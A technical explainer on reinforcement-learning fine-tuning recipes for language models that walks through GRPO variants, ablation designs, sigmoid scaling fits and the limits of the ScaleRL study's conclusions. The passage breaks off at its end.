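# Large ablation sweeps of RL fine-tuning recipes and how far their conclusions can be trusted

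## How RL fine-tuning works and what an ablation changes

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. AI companies use the method mainly to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. It takes a lot of computing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model, at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

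An RL fine-tuning recipe is the full set of algorithm, hyperparameter, data and implementation choices for a run. Researchers usually find out which choices matter through ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a recipe and measure the effect. Since 2025, several groups have run large sweeps of ablations, and their conclusions partly disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment holds fixed, which is hard to see without knowing what happens in a single training step.

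### One training step

For a maths problem with a known answer, the current model writes a group of responses, say eight. The responses differ because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities. A program then extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with the known answer, and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, though some recipes use +1 and −1. This is called a verifiable reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite its problems so that every answer was an integer, because a program can parse a formula containing a square root incorrectly.

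Suppose two of the eight responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives an advantage of 0.75 for each right response and −0.25 for each wrong one. The advantage measures how much better a response did than a baseline, which here is the group's mean. Many recipes also divide by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which turns the advantages into 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a response gets the advantage of the whole response, and the optimiser pushes each token's log-probability up or down in proportion. Because the reward doesn't show where the mistake was, this also pushes down a correct line inside a wrong solution, and only averaging over many samples corrects for that.

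Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise in the update without changing its expected value, provided the baseline does not depend on which token came up. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so any adjustment to the parameters changes them by amounts that add up to zero. The baseline multiplies that zero and so contributes nothing to the expected update. The group mean does depend slightly on each response, since it includes that response's own reward, but this only rescales the update. With G responses, subtracting the full mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times what one would get by subtracting the mean of the other responses. The version that uses the others' mean is called RLOO, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", and is unrelated to leave-one-out ablations.

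Generating responses is slow, so most recipes take several gradient steps on each batch before sampling again. After the first step, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the responses, and the further it drifts, the less those responses represent what it would now write. Recipes therefore limit how far one batch can move any token's probability. The updated model then generates new responses and the cycle repeats, 7,400 times in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. Batch sizes vary considerably. *DAPO* sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and took 16 gradient steps on them, while Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts, also with 16 responses each, for every step.

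### The GRPO objective

Most of the recipes in the sweeps descend from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Training with GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\ell_i\Big],\qquad \ell_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\big(s_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{i,t}\big)$$

$$s_{i,t}=\min\big(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ \hat{A}_i\,c_{i,t}\big),\qquad c_{i,t}=\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$$

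$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- q is a prompt, G the number of responses in its group, o_i the i-th response, |o_i| its length in tokens, and o_{i,t} its t-th token. The tokens before that one are o_{i,<t}.
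- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the probability that the model in training gives to a token. π_old is the same probability under the model that wrote the responses, so ρ measures how far training has moved that token since.
- R_i is the reward of response i and Â_i its advantage. 𝔼 denotes the average over prompts and sampled groups.
- clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and c is the result. s is what one token contributes before the last term, and ℓ_i is what response i contributes in all.
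- D is an estimate of how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the one from which RL started, and β sets the price of moving.

Recipes differ in nearly every term here. GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline, but the baseline can also come from a value model, a second network that predicts the coming reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value model because such a model is typically about as large as the one being trained. The normaliser is the standard deviation that divides the advantage. Some recipes compute it over the whole batch, and others leave it out. Dividing by it cancels the scale of the reward, so rewards of +1 and −1 would have given the eight responses above the same advantages of 1.73 and −0.58.

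The factors 1/G and 1/|o_i| define the loss aggregation, which is the rule for averaging per-token losses into one number. GRPO weights each response equally, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response.

For example, with ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has gone from 0.01 to 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches its limit, because that would be a probability of 1.08. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. Clipping, as designed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective, and still counts in full any change that makes the objective worse.

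The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For each token, GRPO computes x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. The result is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. In its first run, *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and used rewards from a learned reward model, a network trained to predict whether an answer is good. Such a network is reliable only on text similar to its training data, which is a reason to keep the model near its starting point. Liu and colleagues argue that an automatic checker doesn't have this limitation, so they drop the term.

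The formula also doesn't specify what to do when all responses to a prompt are right or all are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so the prompt provides no learning signal in that step. A recipe can leave such prompts in the batch, drop them, or replace them with new ones.

With these parts in hand, the named algorithms take a line each:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) maximises the clipped objective with a learned value model as the baseline.
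- GRPO (2024) keeps PPO's clipping but uses the group mean as the baseline and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- DAPO (2025) is GRPO with a looser upper clipping bound (0.28 against 0.2 below), averaging over all the tokens of a group together, no KL penalty, replacement of all-right and all-wrong prompts, and a penalty on responses that approach the length limit.
- Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right", 2025), which Liu and colleagues proposed, is GRPO without the two divisors, response length and standard deviation.

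*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes each GRPO variant as GRPO with one or two terms changed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates all three methods to the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the prompts where it is zero. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a 2025 newsletter post, warned against treating GRPO as special and added that batching and infrastructure often matter more than small algorithmic details.

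Recipes with the same name can also differ. Liu and colleagues read the code of five open-source PPO implementations and found that all five divide by response length, which the PPO formula does not do. Khatri and colleagues' baseline resembles GRPO but omits the KL penalty and uses DAPO's clipping bounds. Their version of DAPO omits prompt replacement because they consider it similar to using a larger batch. Two papers that report results "against GRPO" may therefore have compared their methods with different recipes.

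### Four designs

The simplest ablation adds one change to a baseline and compares the two. Khatri and colleagues began this way, with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each option. *DAPO* used a cumulative version, in which each change stays in place when the next is added. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, plain GRPO scored 30%. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss raised the score to 36%, the looser clipping bound to 38%, the length penalty to 41%, the new averaging rule to 42%, and replacing prompts to 50%. Each gain, such as the 8 points from replacing prompts or the 1 point from averaging, measures a component's effect only on top of those already added. If the changes were added in another order, the same 20 points might divide quite differently.

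A leave-one-out ablation instead starts from a complete recipe and reverts one component at a time. This tests whether each component is still worth including when all the others are present. Khatri and colleagues did this for their recipe, ScaleRL, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

A full factorial design runs every combination of components, so it answers both questions, but it takes much more compute. ScaleRL combines eight components, and if each has two settings, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, running them all would take about 4.1 million GPU-hours, roughly ten times what the entire study used. Adding each component alone to the baseline, then removing each alone from the full recipe, would cover 18 of the 256.

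The last design compares whole published recipes. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL against recipes modelled on those used for the DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax reasoning models. This is the most useful comparison for a practitioner who wants to copy one of the recipes, but it gives almost no information about why the winner did better, since the recipes differ in many places.

### Interaction between components

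These designs can give opposite verdicts on the same component without any of them being in error. Here are invented test scores, in per cent, for a recipe with two optional components, A and B:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40 | 50 |
| With A | 50 | 50 |

Adding A to the bare baseline raises the score by 10 points, but removing it from the full recipe changes nothing, and the same is true of B. Someone who deleted both because of these leave-one-out results would lose 10 points. This pattern arises when two components fix the same problem, so that either is enough. The opposite pattern is also possible. If every cell were 40 except the one with both A and B, adding either to the baseline would do nothing, while removing either from the full recipe would lower the score by 10. When the effect of one component depends on whether the other is present, statisticians call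 this an interaction. They measure it as the effect of A with B present minus the effect of A with B absent. It is zero only when the two effects add up, and in the table it is 0 − 10 = −10.

Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers, a more precise format, raised the level that their baseline's performance approached with more compute from 0.52 to 0.61. The same fix made little difference in the full ScaleRL recipe with the same 8-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to the loss function, because GRPO-style and DAPO-style losses are sensitive to small numerical mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, and ScaleRL uses another loss. They kept the fix partly because removing it hurt a larger model.

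Some interactions follow from the arithmetic alone. Lambert points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on RL for language models, that if a recipe takes one gradient step per batch, the ratio ρ is always 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling, so an ablation of its clipping bound would have found no effect. That finding would not have applied to the *DAPO* recipe, which makes 16 updates per round.

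### From simulated robots to language models

Researchers in an older branch of RL, who trained simulated bodies to hop, walk or run, had already learned much of this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that random seeds, hyperparameters and the code base could change results considerably. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined why PPO beat its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). The standard PPO code contained nine details, such as reward scaling and a particular network initialisation method, that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. They ran a full factorial on four of these details, with five seeds for each of the 16 combinations, and then tested each algorithm with and without the details. On the Humanoid task, PPO scored 674 without the details and 806 with them, while TRPO scored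 586 and 1,030. Adding the details to both algorithms therefore reversed PPO's lead. Each figure rests on at least 80 trained agents, and the confidence intervals are well apart. However, TRPO got a wider search over which details to use, which may account for some of its lead.

The benefit of clipping, supposedly PPO's central idea, turned out to depend on the task and the other code details. In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues reported an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though a single task made the second average negative. Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping, searched for the best set of code details, and got a score of 831 on Humanoid, compared with 806 for standard PPO. On Walker2d, the version without clipping scored lower than standard PPO, with 2,867 against 3,292.

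In the largest study of the period, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five tasks to compare over 50 choices. They warned that varying one choice while holding related ones fixed may mislead. Testing every combination of choices was infeasible, so they grouped the choices by theme, sampled settings at random within each theme, and looked at which settings appeared among the best 5% of agents. One of the strongest effects came from how the policy was initialized, which papers rarely mentioned. However, they scored agents by average performance over all of training, which mixes how fast an agent learned with how well it performed at the end. That distinction later became one of the main points of dispute for language models.

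None of these studies involved a language model, and a group that wants to train one cannot afford 250,000 runs. When work on reasoning models took off in 2025, the advice soon conflicted. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) list the contradictions that prompted their sweep. GRPO normalises within the group, while a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, normalises over the batch on the grounds that this works better. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step that Dr. GRPO omits. GRPO averages losses within each response, while DAPO averages them across tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues suspected that the papers disagreed because they used different set-ups, training data and starting models, so they re-tested the techniques in one code base, on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how each choice affects the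 whole curve of performance against compute.

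## The case that most recipe details change speed, not final performance

A model's test score at the end of a training run depends on both how good the recipe could eventually make it and how quickly training gets it there. Khatri and colleagues tried to measure these separately. They fitted a curve to accuracy over each run, then compared recipes by the level at which their curves flatten out and by how fast they rise. They concluded that whole recipes flatten out at different levels, but that many of the debated details, such as advantage normalisation, loss aggregation and the selection of training problems, mainly change how fast accuracy rises. If so, a team with plenty of compute can choose whichever of these options are most convenient, because a slower recipe will eventually reach the same accuracy.

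The conclusion rests on two sets of ablations, the additions to the baseline and the leave-one-out runs. Their results differ for several components, which is the main reason the study is hard to interpret.

### The runs

All the main ablations start from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Before any RL, Khatri and colleagues trained it on 32 billion tokens of worked solutions to reasoning problems, so it could already produce a long chain of working. The RL problems came from Polaris-53K, an open collection of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back a random 1,000 of these, sampled 16 answers to each every 100 training steps, and fitted their curves to the average pass rate. "Final performance" in this study therefore means accuracy on new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

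The baseline ablations changed one thing at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Each run took about two days on 80 graphics processors, 64 to write responses and 16 to train on them. Khatri and colleagues kept these runs short because some versions broke down with more training, and they extended the stable ones. They then combined the best settings into ScaleRL and did leave-one-out runs, which reverted one component at a time, at 16,000 GPU-hours (just over eight days) each. Finally, they trained ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, and also tried it with longer responses, with programming problems and on a larger model. Even a budget of 400,000 GPU-hours leaves little for repeats, since seven leave-one-out runs and three runs of the full recipe use 160,000, and the longest run uses another 100,000.

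Here is each of ScaleRL's eight components next to the baseline's setting, with its effect on the asymptote in the baseline ablations:

| Component | Baseline | ScaleRL | Asymptote when added to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of generation and training | Alternating phases | Continuous (PipelineRL) | Similar or slightly higher |
| Loss function | DAPO-style clipping | CISPO | Much higher |
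| Numbers in the final layer | Lower precision | 32-bit (FP32) | 0.61, up from 0.52 |
| Loss aggregation | Equal weight per response | Equal weight per prompt | Highest of three options |
| Advantage normalisation | By group | By batch | About the same |
| All-right and all-wrong prompts | Count towards the batch | Dropped from the batch | Higher |
| Prompts with a pass rate of 90% or more | Stay in later epochs | Dropped for good | Higher |
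| Overlong reasoning | Interrupted | Interrupted | Not compared |

An interruption is a short text that the system inserts at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, stating that time is up and a final answer must follow.

### The curve

The curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to each run is a sigmoid, which is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic scale:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

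C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours. R_C is the pass rate at that point, and R_0 is the pass rate before RL. As C grows, the term (C_mid/C)^B shrinks towards zero, so R_C approaches A, the asymptote. When C equals C_mid, the denominator is 2, so the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint. Each fit holds only for one model and one set of training problems, so RL on other data could take the model past A.

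The fitted values for ScaleRL are A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. In the formula, these values put the model at 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% after 8,000 and 97% after 16,000.

A short comparison can pick the wrong recipe when two curves cross. For example, two invented recipes both start at 0.20 and have B = 2. The faster one has an asymptote of 0.55 and a midpoint of 1,500 GPU-hours, and the slower one has an asymptote of 0.62 and a midpoint of 3,000. The faster recipe leads 0.48 to 0.41 after 3,000 GPU-hours but trails 0.55 to 0.61 after 16,000. Khatri and colleagues therefore chose the option with the higher asymptote wherever they saw a difference in asymptotes, and otherwise chose the more efficient one.

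Fitting all three parameters at once was difficult, so they searched a grid of every A from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005 and 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000. For each pair they found the best B, then kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because accuracy rises almost linearly during that time and the less stable recipes often go through false plateaus. The cut-off hardly mattered in the longest run. Fits that began at 0, 1,500 and 5,000 GPU-hours and ended at 50,000 all gave A = 0.645, and a fit to the entire run gave 0.655.

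Pretraining research usually fits a power law instead, which here would be R_C = A − D/C^B with a constant D. This formula goes to minus infinity as compute approaches zero, so it can describe only the later part of a run. Discarding the early part is a problem because RL runs have few measurements, and even the longest had only about 75 in its fitting range. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to that run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything, but the run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted asymptote to 0.74. The prediction was accurate only when they fitted the late part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, and by then a forecast is of little use.

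The two formulas agree at high compute. When C is much larger than C_mid, the term x = (C_mid/C)^B is small and 1/(1 + x) is approximately 1 − x, which gives

$$R_C\approx A-\frac{(A-R_0)\,C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{B}}{C^{B}}$$

This is a power law with D = (A − R_0)C_mid^B. The sigmoid differs from the power law only at lower compute, where the sigmoid bends, and this bend lets the fit use measurements from the middle of a run.

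The forecasts that Khatri and colleagues checked were accurate. For the leave-one-out runs, they fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 8,000, and for the longest run they predicted the second 50,000 from the first. But the second half of the compute brings only a small part of the gain. By the fitted curves, ScaleRL goes from 90% to 97% of its gain between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, a rise of less than 0.045 in pass rate, and the longest run goes from 93% to 98% in its second half. Forecasting from a run of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours is much harder. If its curve resembles ScaleRL's, the run stops at 65% to 70% of the gain, and estimating the asymptote means predicting the remaining third. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*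 (2026) mostly fits only a local slope.

### Whole recipes level off at different heights

Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with four recipes modelled on published ones, running all of them in their own code base on the same problems. ScaleRL had the highest asymptote, 0.61. In slides for their ICLR 2026 talk, they concluded that longer training "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe".

The other recipes are approximations. The DeepSeek version uses GRPO's loss with both clipping bounds at 0.2. The Qwen version follows DAPO but with an upper bound of 0.26 instead of 0.28. The Magistral version is similar but uses PipelineRL. The MiniMax version contains two of ScaleRL's main parts, the CISPO loss and the 32-bit final layer. DAPO replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. Khatri and colleagues left this step out, partly because a generator that drew many such prompts would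 have delayed the others in their system. To compensate, they gave the Qwen and MiniMax versions batches of 1,280 responses. After dropping the uninformative prompts, these recipes still had more responses than ScaleRL's batch of 768, so the substitution probably didn't hurt them.

Khatri and colleagues single out ScaleRL and the MiniMax version, which share those two parts, as following their predicted curves closely when training continued. The DeepSeek version became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, which makes its asymptote hard to interpret, because a recipe that breaks down never reaches the level projected from its early curve. The comparison is good evidence that more compute can't always make up for a poor choice of recipe.

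### Adding components to the baseline

Khatri and colleagues first tested the timing of generation and training. In the traditional arrangement, which they call PPO-off-policy, the trainer takes several gradient steps on each large set of responses, and processors sit idle between phases. PipelineRL keeps the generators running. After each update, the trainer sends the new parameters to the generators, which switch to them even in the middle of a response. The trainer can get at most eight steps ahead. PipelineRL had a similar asymptote and a much higher B, largely because it cuts idle time, and they made it part of the baseline for the remaining ablations.

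The choice of loss function made a larger difference. Under DAPO-style clipping, a token in a correct response whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.03 drops out of the update, because its ratio ρ of 3 is far above the upper limit of 1.28. CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimisation), which MiniMax introduced, keeps every token and limits only its weight. The loss for one token is

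$$-\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho,\varepsilon_{\max})\big)\,\hat{A}\,\log\pi_\theta$$

where sg means that the optimiser treats the bracket as a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried caps of 4, 5 and 8, and under any of these the token in the example would still count, with a weight of 3. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, relays MiniMax's reason for the change. Words with which a model starts to reconsider its reasoning, such as "wait", are rare at first, so their ratios jump after one update and ordinary clipping then removes them.

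They also tested GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), from the Qwen team, which computes one ratio for the whole response and clips it. Both CISPO and GSPO reached a much higher asymptote than the DAPO loss, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training. Some GSPO runs also collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, but repeated restarts failed on a larger one, and a search for bugs found none.

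The best-documented effect is the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 from using a 32-bit final layer, which reduces the numerical mismatch between generator and trainer. MiniMax's engineers had already traced much of that mismatch to the final layer. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer, with the same parameters, computed 0.012, the ratio ρ of the trainer's probability to the generator's would be 1.2, which is GRPO's upper limit, before any learning had happened.

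The complete ScaleRL recipe also has an asymptote of 0.61. Taken at face value, one numerical fix brought the baseline to the level that all eight components reach together, so the others would add only speed and stability. The comparison is rough because the baseline with the fix ran for only about 6,000 GPU-hours, but it fits what happened when Khatri and colleagues removed components.

### Removing components from ScaleRL

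Seven leave-one-out variants each change one component of the recipe. One goes back to PPO-off-policy, one replaces the CISPO loss with the DAPO loss, and one removes the 32-bit fix from the final layer. The other four average the loss within each response, normalise advantages by group, keep all-right and all-wrong prompts in the batch, or replace interruptions with a length penalty. All seven reached nearly the same asymptote, within a margin of 0.02, even though CISPO and the 32-bit fix had the clearest effects on the baseline.

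Khatri and colleagues then compared how fast the variants climb. A difficulty is that a fit can trade one parameter against another, so that a slightly lower A comes with a higher B. They therefore averaged A over all the runs, fixed it at that value and fitted each curve again. Rearranging the sigmoid gives

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{B}}{\dfrac{A-R_0}{R_C-R_0}-1}=C^{B}$$

and on logarithmic axes the right-hand side is a straight line with slope B. ScaleRL had the steepest slope, 2.01, and the variant with the DAPO loss had 1.77. If both curves had the same midpoint, reaching 90% of the eventual gain would take the DAPO variant about 16% more compute, and reaching 95% about 22% more. That is worth having in a run that costs 100,000 GPU-hours, though it is far smaller than the effect of the loss function in the baseline ablations seemed to be.

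Fixing A at a common value turns real differences in A of less than 0.02 into apparent differences in speed. If one variant levels off slightly lower than the rest, forcing its fit towards the common asymptote makes its curve seem to approach that level more slowly, which shows up as a lower B. The leave-one-out runs support the claim that no single component of ScaleRL has a large effect on the asymptote for this model, but they can't show that the small remaining differences are purely differences in speed.

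### Why the two sets of ablations disagree

The most natural explanation is that the 32-bit layer and the CISPO loss are redundant, because both may protect training from the same numerical mismatch. Khatri and colleagues' account of the 32-bit result suggests this, and later work makes it plausible. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary systems with one in which the generator and trainer agree exactly. The comparison showed that mismatch alone can destabilise training, and that well-configured corrections in the algorithm nearly remove the harm.

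*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of one fix making another unnecessary. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, diverged twice, even with truncated importance sampling, which caps the ratio between the probabilities computed by the training and inference systems. Training in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits, was stable, and adding truncated importance sampling to it made no noticeable difference to the gap between the two systems' probabilities.

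The baseline's instability probably contributed as well. It broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were hitting the length limit. Such responses shrink the effective batch, and runs with this many usually got worse and did not recover. The version with the 32-bit layer lasted to about 6,000 GPU-hours and the one with CISPO to about 7,000. The fit excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours and used one measurement roughly every 150, so the baseline's asymptote of 0.52 rests on about 13 points from a run that was close to failing. Its distance from 0.61 may partly reflect how long each version stayed stable. In ScaleRL, fewer than 5% of responses hit the limit for most of training, so a component that mainly adds stability has little left to improve.

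These explanations are compatible, but a few more runs could have distinguished between them. The most useful would remove both CISPO and the 32-bit layer from ScaleRL, but Khatri and colleagues report no run that removes two components at once. If the asymptote fell towards 0.52 without them, that would confirm redundancy. If it stayed at 0.61, some other part of ScaleRL, perhaps prompt filtering, must be enough to keep training healthy.

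Khatri and colleagues argue against leaving a component at its default just because removing it makes little difference, since a component that looks redundant in one setting may be decisive in another. Their main evidence is that removing the 32-bit layer harmed the larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They defend CISPO as faster than the DAPO loss and much less sensitive to the exact clipping limit, which changes the asymptote when the DAPO loss is used.

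The answer is convincing for the 32-bit layer and CISPO. It also changes the reason for using them, since they were first included because they raised the asymptote and are now kept as a precaution. Khatri and colleagues offer no comparable test for the other components, such as batch-level normalisation or averaging by prompt. A reader with a different model therefore has some reason to copy the 32-bit layer and CISPO, but less reason to think that the rest of the list matters.

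### Where the paper is inconsistent

Khatri and colleagues give different answers about whether the timing of generation and training affects the asymptote. In the abstract, they list the off-policy algorithm among the details that mainly change efficiency. In the main text, they call the asymptotes of PipelineRL and PPO-off-policy similar, but in a figure caption they describe PipelineRL as slightly better at high compute. In an appendix, they state that the choice does change the asymptote and is therefore one of the most consequential decisions in RL training. The leave-one-out run with PPO-off-policy ended within the 0.02 margin of the others, which favours the abstract's claim. They kept the abstract's wording for the conference version, and in their slides they list PipelineRL under training efficiency.

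The inconsistency affects more than one component. In the baseline ablations, averaging the loss by prompt, dropping all-right and all-wrong prompts, and dropping easy prompts all raised the asymptote. Yet the abstract lists loss aggregation and curriculum (the selection of problems) among the details that mainly affect efficiency. For aggregation, this matches the leave-one-out runs. Those runs would also put the loss function and the 32-bit layer on that list, since removing either from ScaleRL barely changed the asymptote of the 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues' slides still list both under "higher asymptote", following the baseline ablations. Whether a detail is classified as raising the asymptote or changing the speed therefore depends partly on which set of ablations is used for that component.

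The evidence that the curriculum changes only speed is weaker still. The legend of the leave-one-out plot lists no run that puts the easy prompts back, so the main evidence on the curriculum is the baseline ablation, in which the curriculum raised the asymptote.

### The 0.02 margin

Fitted asymptotes vary between runs of the same recipe, so a small gap between two recipes may be noise. Khatri and colleagues measured this variation by training ScaleRL three times. The fitted asymptotes varied by at most ±0.015, which they rounded up to a margin of 0.02 and applied to comparisons between other recipes.

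Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If errors are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the calculated one. The margin is also narrow for comparing two single runs, because both vary. If the three asymptotes had been 0.595, 0.610 and 0.625, their standard deviation would be 0.015, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.021. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than 0.02 about a third of the time.

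All three runs also used the most stable recipe in the study. Recipes prone to breaking down probably vary more from run to run, but Khatri and colleagues report no repeated runs of them. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 is likely real because it is more than four times the margin, but nobody measured the margin for a baseline close to collapse. Smaller improvements in the baseline ablations are harder to trust.

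If the true margin is wider than assumed, the leave-one-out variants are still indistinguishable, but this is weaker evidence that the components don't affect final performance. A component that added 0.02 to the asymptote would go unnoticed, and 0.02 is more than a fifth of the distance between 0.52 and 0.61. Several components of that size could together produce an improvement that a practitioner would want.

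Khatri and colleagues give no error margin for B, which they consider hard to estimate because it would depend on A. They claim only that a recipe with a higher B after refitting is at least as efficient. When they varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 and kept the batch the same size, B ranged from 1.92 to 2.44 and A from 0.585 to 0.610, and they described the curves as essentially unchanged. That range in B is about twice the gap between CISPO and the DAPO loss. Each fit had its own A, which exaggerates the spread, but the variation is still a reason not to rank the leave-one-out variants by small differences in B. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which uses the same kind of curve, repeats each fit 100 times and uses the results only to supplement long runs, never to replace them.

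### What the study held fixed

The study has no result on whether a KL penalty affects speed or the asymptote, because the baseline has no such penalty and no ablation adds one. Khatri and colleagues left it out because the Magistral and MiniMax teams had done so in their large runs, which is a reasonable precedent. But they also cite ProRL, an earlier study that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and relied on a KL penalty, among other methods, to keep training stable.

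None of the recipes has a value model, although Khatri and colleagues mention VAPO, which uses one and outperformed GRPO and DAPO in its developers' tests. They also list a single learning rate for RL, 5 × 10⁻⁷. If some variants would have done better with another rate, part of the apparent difference between components could be due to how well that rate suits them.

The starting model and the data were nearly constant too. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) calls these the main open questions, and adds that supervised training on reasoning traces is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to solve most problems in sets like Polaris. The full recipe still trained predictably in the runs on Scout and on a mixture of maths and code, but the only ablation repeated in those settings was the one on the 32-bit layer.

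Finally, Wolfe points out that the time an RL run takes varies a great deal between software frameworks, so a GPU-hour doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computation. This matters most for PipelineRL, whose advantage comes largely from keeping processors busy. A team whose system already has little idle time should expect a smaller gain from it. A team that generates much longer responses might see a larger one, because a few slow responses can hold up a whole batch.

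## The case that a few standard components are enough

Khatri and colleagues found that they could remove any single component from their full recipe without much harm. Other groups started with only a few standard components and found that these can be enough to train small models that match those trained with much more elaborate recipes on maths tests. This finding is useful to anyone choosing a starting point, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining components do nothing, because the most prominent comparisons involve models that other groups trained on different data.

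### The argument for starting plain

Minimalists suspect that many techniques repair problems that earlier techniques caused. The KL penalty is a plausible example, because in a long training run it can grow until it holds back learning. Hu, Liu and colleagues therefore reset the reference model from time to time in ProRL v2, their recipe for training small models over thousands of steps. A recipe without a KL penalty doesn't need such resets. ProRL's gains still shrank after thousands of steps, and NVIDIA, which developed it, reports that performance stagnated or even began to fall. To address this, its successor, BroRL, samples 512 responses for each prompt.

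He, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *JustRL* that researchers often justify a new technique by pointing to unstable training, but test it on top of a recipe that already contains several others. Nobody can then tell whether the technique fixes a basic difficulty of RL or a side effect of the existing recipe. The paper lists nine earlier recipes for small maths models and marks which of nine kinds of technique each one uses. By its count, ProRL v2 uses six and Polaris seven.

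He and colleagues recommend training a plain recipe for a long time first, and adding a component only when the plain recipe demonstrably fails. They acknowledge that some of the extra techniques may help, for instance when rewards are noisy or compute is very limited.

### Lite PPO

In *Tricks or Traps?* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues ended their sweep by combining the two components that had worked best in their tests. The conference version, published at ICLR 2026, has the same conclusion.

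The sweep covered four starting models, namely Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a pretrained-only and an instruction-tuned version. There were three training sets of 5,000 maths problems:

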